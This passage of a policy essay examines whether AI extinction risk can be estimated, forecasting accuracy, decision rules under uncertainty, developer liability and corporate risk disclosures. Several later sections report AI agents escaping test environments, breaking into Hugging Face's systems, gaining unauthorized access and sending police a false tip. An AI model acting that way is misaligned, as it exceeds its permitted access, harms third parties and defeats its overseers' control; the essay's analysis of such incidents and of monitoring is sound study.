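The counts alone do not establish that reading. The business category includes companies other than AI developers, and the companies that cited little may not be the ones that demanded evidence. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses. Citation counts also do not measure quality, and the tobacco industry supported plenty of sound research. Tran and colleagues did not analyse how commenters used their sources, and they could not measure the effect on regulators because many of the proposals had not yet led to regulation.

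## The claim that the probability of AI catastrophe cannot be estimated

Several of the loudest critics of SB 1047 represented companies or investors that might have lost money under the bill. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, do not sell AI models. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that the figures people quote for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity have no sound basis, and that governments should not use them to justify restricting AI.

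The two have some stake in the debate, because they have a reputation as critics of exaggerated claims about AI. But doubting the danger doesn't bring them sales or protect them from lawsuits, so the claim is better evidence from them than from a developer. They also explain their reasons in full, so readers can judge the argument without worrying much about who made it.

### Why the published figures may be guesses

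Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They therefore think citizens can ask it for evidence, as a listener would ask anyone who announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a theory or their own good judgement, and that all of these fail for extinction by AI.

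Insurers estimate risk from records of similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build an AI more intelligent than people, or to lose control of it. They concede that the problem is one of degree, because no event has a single correct reference class. The experts who disagreed about the Japan Trench had the same difficulty.

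A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and politics, which no equation describes well. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison is weak and does not address whether people would lose control.

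The remaining way to estimate the probability is by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 the best exercise of this kind. Its organisers brought together 169 people, some of them experts and the rest "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Participants debated for months and could earn money by persuading each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph. Few people changed their minds. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, which Narayanan and Kapoor found was mostly the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent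 AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better record on other questions is little reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of rare events, because rare events hardly affect a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

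Those figures depend on an assumption that makes the comparison much harder than it needs to be. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each receives swamps the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions and nothing else changes, about 100,000 are enough under either rule. If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Grosser errors show up sooner. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% had been right, the chance of that would have been only:

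0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of overestimate "empirically undetectable". Organisers could test forecasters on several hundred rare events, although the XPT had only 172 questions in all. But such a test would measure skill at forecasting other kinds of rare events, and nobody knows whether that skill would carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may add to the bias. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to report a figure near the top of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge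 that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

They oppose restricting AI development, but they still want governments to adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible" and to respond faster to new evidence.

### Does ignorance favour either side?

Supporters of forecasting answer that people who avoid numbers use words instead, and that words are vaguer. One official who hears that a danger is "unlikely" may think of 1% and another of 30%. Someone who raises their estimate from 1% to 5% after an accident shows how much the accident changed their view, and others can hold them to the new estimate later.

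Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains a good example of how numbers can reveal disagreement, though they use it to make the opposite point. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that putting the chance of AI doom at only 15% made her an optimist. They cite this as evidence that people interpret the same number in very different ways, and add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. That would put their own limit at around 0.015%. Because both sides gave numbers, readers can see how far apart they are, which they couldn't have done if Khan had said only that she was optimistic.

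This shows that probabilities are useful in discussion. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept that, but they object to governments using probabilities to justify restrictions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses that objection more directly. The engineers who warned NASA before the Challenger disaster had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is one of the options, a decision maker cannot avoid choosing and has to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion.

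The comparison is fair up to a point, but the shuttle engineers had damaged seals from earlier flights to examine, and nobody has examined an AI system that came close to killing everyone. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the worry that imagining a large enough disaster could justify banning almost anything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept this, since they think those probabilities are guesses.

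Their own position has a more serious weakness. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe). A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can say this if nobody can estimate the risk. Judging whether restrictions would make extinction more likely involves the same unprecedented event, with no better reference class, theory or forecasting record to rely on.

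Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people can know whether a policy raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Someone with no idea how often houses burn down still knows that removing the smoke alarm increases the danger. Another reader pointed out that governments need to know the direction anyway, because they can't tell from an overall probability of disaster how much any policy would change it. But Narayanan and Kapoor would then have to show that restrictions increase the risk, which they left to a later essay. Supporters of restrictions can make the same reply, but they would have to show that restrictions reduce the risk.

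The burden of proof does not settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who would restrict AI, because restrictions limit what people may do. This is a reasonable principle of legitimate government, but people whom a developer exposes to danger can appeal to it too. They never agreed to bear the risk, and could demand a justification that they cannot reasonably reject.

### How even odds can produce almost any number

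The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approached the estimate from the other end by asking how humanity might survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Governments might ban the research. Powerful AI systems might turn out to have goals that are compatible with human survival, which researchers call alignment. Or people might reliably detect dangerous systems and switch them off, which the philosophers call oversight. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each of the others fails given that the earlier ones have. Someone with no idea about any of them might give each an even chance:

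0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how little this figure means. Some oversight methods would use AI systems that are already aligned, so they are unavailable if alignment has failed. If half the methods are of this kind, oversight has a 75% chance of failing, and the risk rises to 9.375%. Separating out the methods that depend on a successful ban raises it further, to about 10.4%.

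People may also survive in some way that nobody has thought of. Giving this possibility an even chance halves the original figure to 3.125%. If there are four separate unknown ways to survive, each with an even chance, the figure drops to 0.39%. Someone who knows nothing and gives everything even odds can therefore arrive at 10% or at less than half a percent, depending on how they divide up the possibilities. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catastrophe a specific probability or even a range, only a number that depends on an assumption about the unknown possibilities.

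The philosopher Leonard Dung is more hopeful about estimating a range for the probability. Ways of surviving that nobody has thought of can only lower the risk, so an estimate that leaves them out is an upper limit. Arguments that describe particular routes to disaster miss other routes, so they give a lower limit. Using both methods would produce a range. If the lower limit were above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

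Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit, but they doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The friend might stay away for a reason that isn't on the host's list, but a sensible list covers most reasons. However, hosts can make good lists because they have experience of friends missing parties, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophe. Dung's range has a related problem, because each limit is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. For example, an upper limit of 6.25% calculated from four guesses of 50% is also a guess. The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree, since they can compare their figures for alignment or for a ban instead of arguing about the overall probability.

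### What forecasters got wrong about AI

"AI risk" combines several questions: how capable AI will become, when it will gain particular dangerous skills, whether people will misuse it or lose control of it, and whether society could contain the damage. Forecasters have much more evidence about some of these than others. Researchers test new models constantly, and police can count frauds committed with AI, but there is no past case of people losing control of a system more capable than themselves. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of measurable milestones. But they warn that a milestone can be too easy to mean much. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance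 in graduate exams.

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
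| Actual score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four questions, so they are not independent tests. However, the forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

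Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended existing trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the formula either.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusted the extinction estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters usually outperform specialists. That advice is weakened by the results on AI progress, where the specialists did better. But the Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show whom to believe about extinction.

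The underestimates began before the XPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised a contest to predict how AI models would score on tests such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the results fell in "the far right tail" of what both experts and superforecasters had predicted. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd came closest. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters were still guessing too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports that everyone underestimated progress, but it states that experts did so by more than forecasters, so it is unclear which group deserves more trust. An observer can try to correct for an error that keeps recurring in the same direction, but the correction will mislead if progress slows.

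More evidence is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute has assembled panels on AI progress and on whether AI could help people cause epidemics, and in 2025 it was planning to question one group of experts repeatedly to track how their views change. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

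### Steady averages and sudden abilities

Since a formula that extends past trends is so hard to beat, the trend may be the best guide to how capable AI will become. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen in almost a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The score has risen by 14 points a year, from about 137 to 162 in June 2026.

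Extending that line to November 2026 gives about 168. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 174. The line was about six points too low, or roughly five months of progress. That is a modest error for such a simple method, but the human forecasters also underestimated progress.

Particular abilities improve much less steadily. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still scoring below 10% in early 2026 on the hardest section of FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics test. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88%. The index rose only from 150 to 162 between these two models.

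Arithmetic partly explains jumps like this. If the problems in a test are about equally hard, models fail nearly all of them until their ability approaches the required level, and soon afterwards solve nearly all of them. Averaging over many tests of different difficulty smooths these jumps out. A high average is also weak evidence of how well a model would do a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

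It is therefore fairly safe to predict that next year's best model will be more capable overall, but much harder to predict whether it will be able to break into a power grid or help someone make a virus. Danger depends mostly on specific skills like these. A developer can still test for them once the model exists, even if nobody could have predicted when they would appear.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

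Weighing a precaution's cost against the average loss it would prevent requires a probability, and even a tiny one can dominate the calculation if the loss is extinction. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the long-run risk of extinction looks almost negligible. A planner acting for the public would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if the planner valued the future nearly as much as the present. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

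Other decision rules require less agreement. The table gives invented losses for three policies, where higher numbers are worse:

| Policy | AI proves manageable | AI proves dangerous and a ban would work | AI proves dangerous and a ban would backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the most capable models | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| Carry on as before | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Test models and prepare to halt them | 5 | 55 | 55 |

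The last column is based on a possibility Grossi raises. A ban could cut off research funding, and if someone built a powerful system anyway, the methods for controlling it would be out of date. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where accidents led countries to stop developing reactors and may have left them running older, less safe ones.

A cautious lawmaker might choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the choice is between banning AI development and letting it continue, and the worst loss from letting it continue is 100. If the lawmaker ignores the chance that a ban would backfire, the ban's worst loss is 40, so the lawmaker chooses the ban. Including that chance raises the ban's worst loss to 120, and the lawmaker lets development continue, despite having learned nothing about how likely any of these outcomes is. Since adding one sufficiently bad outcome can change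 the choice, each side has a reason to add disasters that the other's policy might cause.

Another rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances. The largest regret is 65 for the ban, 60 for carrying on and 15 for testing, so this rule favors testing. But the figures in the table depend on the assumption that testing would avoid almost half of the damage. If testing reduced the loss only from 100 to 95, the ban would have the smallest maximum regret, at 30.

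People can also work with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If we assume for simplicity that a ban would work, carrying on is best when the chance of danger is below 10%, a ban is best above 62.5%, and testing has the lowest average loss in between. People who agree that the chance is somewhere between 15% and 50% can therefore choose testing without settling on a number. A range from 1% to 90% doesn't settle the choice, because each of the three options is best in some part of it. The range in the XPT was about as unhelpfully wide in relative terms, since Narayanan and Kapoor point out that high estimates among the AI experts were at least 100 times the low ones among the superforecasters.

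Narayanan and Kapoor advise looking for policies that do reasonably well whichever estimate is right. This is sensible, but they also require a policy to help even if the risk is negligible, which is a stricter condition than it sounds. In the table, testing loses 5 units if AI proves manageable, so it fails the condition, even though it loses 45 fewer units than carrying on if AI proves dangerous. Fire insurance would fail too, because nobody would buy it if the risk of fire were negligible. Some testing might pass by bringing other benefits, such as more reliable products. The reader who questioned their confidence about restrictions also asked whether policies shouldn't be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

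The precautionary principle, which European regulators often invoke, has a similar weakness. Roughly, it tells decision makers to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that it does not specify how many decisions to consider at once. Suppose each release of a new model carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A regulator looking at a single release sees a large benefit and a very small risk, and allows it. Over 100 such releases, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

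1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A regulator considering all 100 releases together might ban them. Vredenburgh argues that if a government considers each release separately, the principle may even require it to go ahead, because the benefits of each release are so much larger than its risk. Developers will prefer that regulators consider one model at a time, while campaigners for a ban will want them to add up the risks of every model that anyone might release this century.

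## AI developers, liability and warnings about their own products

A court may well have to decide what an AI developer should have expected, but it rarely needs the probability of human extinction, because lawsuits usually concern harm that has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

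OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said in the same statement that it expected such attacks to become "more commonplace" as models get better at hacking. The two remarks are consistent, because people can expect an event that has never happened before. OpenAI did not say that nobody could have expected the breach. However, a company defending a lawsuit over a similar event would gain by treating "this has never happened before" as if it meant "we could not have expected it".

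### What people had written before July 2026

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw the breach as the first real case of a developer losing control of an AI system, which researchers "have long worried about". OpenAI could have learned more from some of the earlier warnings than from others.

The broadest warning came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he tried to "map out the risks that we are about to face". The Irish Times' *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes him as saying people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". A month later, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) devoted an issue to what the first major cyberattacks using AI would look like. Neither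 warning was specific enough for an engineer at OpenAI to know what to fix.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of why it was needed. But the bill's draft is dated 13 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced an intrusion three days later, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days after that. Hindsight bias therefore can't explain why the drafters thought developers needed a way to stop their models.

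The developers' own experience came closest to a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, a model it was using internally, had gained unauthorized access. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal system that had escaped its restricted environment. An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Booth that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". This is one person's word, but OpenAI's disclosure supports it. These earlier escapes are much better evidence than the uncorroborated reports that US intelligence held before September 2001, because the escapes had already happened inside the companies.

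Several experts thought OpenAI could have prevented the breach. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, as saying that the test itself was "totally normal" and that companies had run similar ones for years. But Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have cut its test systems off from the outside world. Stephen Casper, who had earlier criticised the demand for evidence before regulation, noted that OpenAI had only just announced a way of monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step separately. He thought such monitoring should be standard. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited the safety of nuclear plants, told Booth that plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

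All of these experts knew about the breach when they spoke, and Saxe admitted he did not know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. The anonymous employee offered a partial defence, saying nobody can patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do". That may be true of the route the agents took. But disconnecting a test system doesn't require predicting the route, just as airlines could have locked cockpit doors without knowing who would attack.

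OpenAI may also have known less than it could have. The employee said that OpenAI carefully monitored its agents on one internal platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. A company that does not monitor its most dangerous tests will have fewer records of earlier near misses. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this to stay ignorant, and it may have thought the tests were harmless.

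Outsiders know about most of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. California's SB 53 and a similar New York law require reports only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The AI Kill Switch Act would also cover cases in which a developer loses control, but only outside "structured testing". The July breach, which the bill's sponsors cited, began during a test, so the bill might not have required a report of it.

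In October Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had started filling in US visa applications and had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) says Anthropic had apparently only just found these actions in its logs, months after they happened. The White House then ordered AI companies to disclose any such incidents immediately. If they comply, each disclosure will make it harder for any of them to claim to be surprised by the next incident.

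### How the law treats surprise

To win a negligence case, an injured party has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A reasonable company guards only against harm that it has reason to expect. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand tested for carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that loss. A developer that says it could not have foreseen the harm is therefore claiming that a reasonable company would have put the probability close to zero.

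Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how the two sides describe it. Anthropic's disclosure in April had already shown that something like "an AI agent breaking out of a test and into computers it had no right to use" could happen, but probably nobody had thought of "OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test". Courts generally ask about the kind of harm rather than its details, which favours the broader description, but the lawyers can still argue over how broad it should be.

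Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. Defence lawyers often plead long lists of this kind to keep every argument available, so the phrase "unforeseeable use" is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's rules, which forbade people to use ChatGPT for self-harm, because a company that prohibits a use must have expected that somebody might try it.

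Strict liability would remove most of this argument. Kahn gives the example of a tiger. In many places the owner has to pay if the animal hurts someone, however carefully the owner kept it. Support for treating AI developers similarly was growing in October 2026, as companies disclosed more incidents and their leaders' warnings became more urgent. Supporters hope strict liability would force developers to adopt better safety controls.

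Suppose, as an invented example, that a product has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100 units, an average loss of 5. The developer could test the product, find the fault and repair it for 3 units, and the public would want it to. Suppose also that when a company never ran the test, courts deciding negligence cases accept, four times out of five, its claim that the harm was a surprise.

| Liability rule | Developer's average cost if it does nothing | Cost of testing and repair | Cheaper for the developer |
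|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 1 | 3 | Do nothing |
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | 5 | 3 | Test and repair |
| Strict liability, developer can pay at most 40 | 2 | 3 | Do nothing |

Under negligence, a developer saves money by deliberately not finding out about its product's risks. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk, so ignorance is no longer an advantage. This works only if the developer can afford to pay. A company that would go bankrupt after paying 40% of the damages has no financial reason to worry about the other 60%.

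When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Liability may also fail to make companies take precautions. In Japan, TEPCO was strictly liable for nuclear accidents, but its managers still put off protecting the Fukushima plant.

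Kahn lists several drawbacks of strict liability, including that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Zoe Lofgren raised the same concern about SB 1047's effect on open source. A developer that must pay when a hospital misuses its model, for example, may prefer to sell medical services itself so that it can supervise the work. That could leave a few AI companies with even more power.

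Strict liability does not always stop a defendant from pleading ignorance. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer accused of failing to warn customers can defend itself by showing that nobody could have known of the risk, even under strict liability. Legislators who want to stop AI developers from making this argument would have to write a rule closer to the one for people who keep tigers, who are liable for the harm the animals cause even if they had no reason to think them dangerous.

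### Planning for the day after a catastrophe

The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working out how the public and politicians would react to a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Much of the planning consisted of educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after such an event.

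An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of possible scenarios to help it prepare, but that these are "not treated as inevitable." Anthropic declined to comment. As Kahn points out, Axios did not cite specific sources for what the executives anticipated, so outsiders can't easily check the report.

OpenAI's reply would help against an accusation that it knew a disaster was coming, but much less against a claim that the disaster was foreseeable, because a harm can be foreseeable without being likely. Few drivers expect to crash on the way to work, but they can all foresee that they might, and the law requires them to drive carefully.

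Public warnings would similarly weaken a developer's later claim of surprise. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies told organisations that they had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The next month, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). If such an attack happened in 2027, the companies that signed the August letter could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen it.

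The warnings would matter less for other harms. A company's prediction of cyberattacks does not show that it could foresee its model giving someone the wrong dose of a medicine. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, but a judge could infer almost nothing from that figure about whether a smaller accident was foreseeable.

Companies could also use their warnings as a defence. Tobacco companies argued that everyone knew smoking was dangerous and that smokers had therefore accepted the risk. After an attack on a hospital, an AI developer could similarly say that it had warned hospitals to strengthen their defences and this one had not listened. The argument might have some force against a customer who had read the warning and bought the product anyway. It would be much weaker against a hospital that never bought the product, or against Hugging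 Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

If courts treat every planning document as an admission, though, companies may stop writing them. TEPCO's executives spent years in court over a wave estimate that a company less willing to investigate the risk would never have commissioned. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because allowing it would discourage repairs, but that rule doesn't protect plans made before the accident. Under strict liability, a developer must pay whether or not it foresaw the harm, so it loses less by writing down the risks it foresees.

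### The suspicion that alarm is good for business

Some critics believe AI companies gain more from exaggerating the danger than from denying it. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said the most advanced American models were dangerous, and that governments should regulate them and outsiders should test them before release. US midterm elections were approaching, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

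Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that help kill people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that OpenAI had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. President Donald Trump rejected the warnings, calling talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

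Trump denied that the danger existed rather than calling it uncertain, and a denial needs its own evidence. He also had something to gain, because AI had been a major driver of economic growth and his deals with technology companies had tied the economy more closely to their success.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry and finds that their methods are almost opposite. Cigarette makers asked for more research into harm that was already happening, while AI executives warn of harm that might happen one day. In March 2023 some executives, including Elon Musk, called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them stopped development. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with problems such as discrimination. By September the president of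 the European Commission was repeating the companies' language about extinction, and a few months later she was pushing to weaken much of the law.

This order of events could be explained by a deliberate diversion or, more simply, politicians may have begun to worry about more powerful systems because they had just seen ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of 2022. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, and he offers no internal document like the tobacco memo that described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt". His remark in April 2026 that the warnings rest more on films like *The Terminator* than on facts also became harder to defend after the July breach.

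*At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) traces the tactic of spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt to the 1970s, when a former IBM engineer accused the company's sales staff of frightening customers away from his products. The paper argues that AI companies advertise the danger of their own products to suggest that only they can be trusted to control them. Its examples include the decisions by OpenAI in 2019 to hold back GPT-2 and by Anthropic in April 2026 not to release Mythos generally.

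Alarm probably does help the companies in some ways, since a product that might be dangerous also sounds powerful. But Kherroubi Garcia goes too far in concluding that people should see the warnings only as an attempt to manufacture trust. If a company would give a warning whether or not its models were dangerous, the warning is not evidence of danger or safety. People also have evidence besides the warnings, such as the July attack, which Hugging Face detected itself and reported to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

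A developer that sincerely believes its warnings should be willing to lose money over them. OpenAI's pause in training presumably cost it money, although a pause can also be good publicity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. That condition would be self-serving for a company that wanted to avoid slowing down, but it would also be reasonable for one that thought a less careful rival would overtake it.

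A company that warns the public about its own products makes it less believable, in a later legal case, that the harm surprised it, so the warning is some evidence of sincerity. The evidence is weaker when the warning is about someone else's product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" in October 2026, but Kahn reports that he blamed increasingly powerful open-source models. OpenAI sells access to its leading models instead of giving them away, so stricter rules for open-source models might hurt its competitors more than OpenAI.

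### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to its business. If it leaves one out, investors can sue and regulators can punish it, but it loses little by listing a risk that never materialises. It is therefore more surprising for a company to omit a risk from these documents than from a speech.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, filed with the US financial regulator. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers also read the sentences about AI risks from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed American technology companies. On average, each company wrote about 11 sentences on legal risks from AI, such as new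 regulations, and 8 on competition, but only 5 on harm to society. None of the 50 mentioned the danger that an AI system might acquire abilities that could cause mass harm.

Much of the language was vague. The large technology companies often attributed possible harm to others who might misuse their systems, and seldom mentioned their own part in building them. But these reports only have to cover risks to the company, so a company could take a danger to the public seriously and still not be required to mention it there.

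Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, avoided part of this problem by looking at ethics policies and other public documents as well as annual reports. They checked whether each of the world's 100 largest listed companies, and a random 100 of the next 900, acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. They estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage points.

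They also compared the companies' documents with the judgements of 272 experts. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe. The contrast is clearest among the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI:

| Risk | Developers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination by AI systems | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| AI systems acting against human goals | 2 of 13 (15%) |

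These figures count against the theory that the AI industry as a whole uses distant dangers to hide present ones. In their formal documents, big listed developers such as Google and Meta usually acknowledged discrimination, which is already happening, and rarely mentioned losing control of an AI system. The theory could still be true of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not in the sample because neither was listed then. Saeri and colleagues collected nearly all of the documents before the July breach, and some companies may have changed what they say since. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence over the results.

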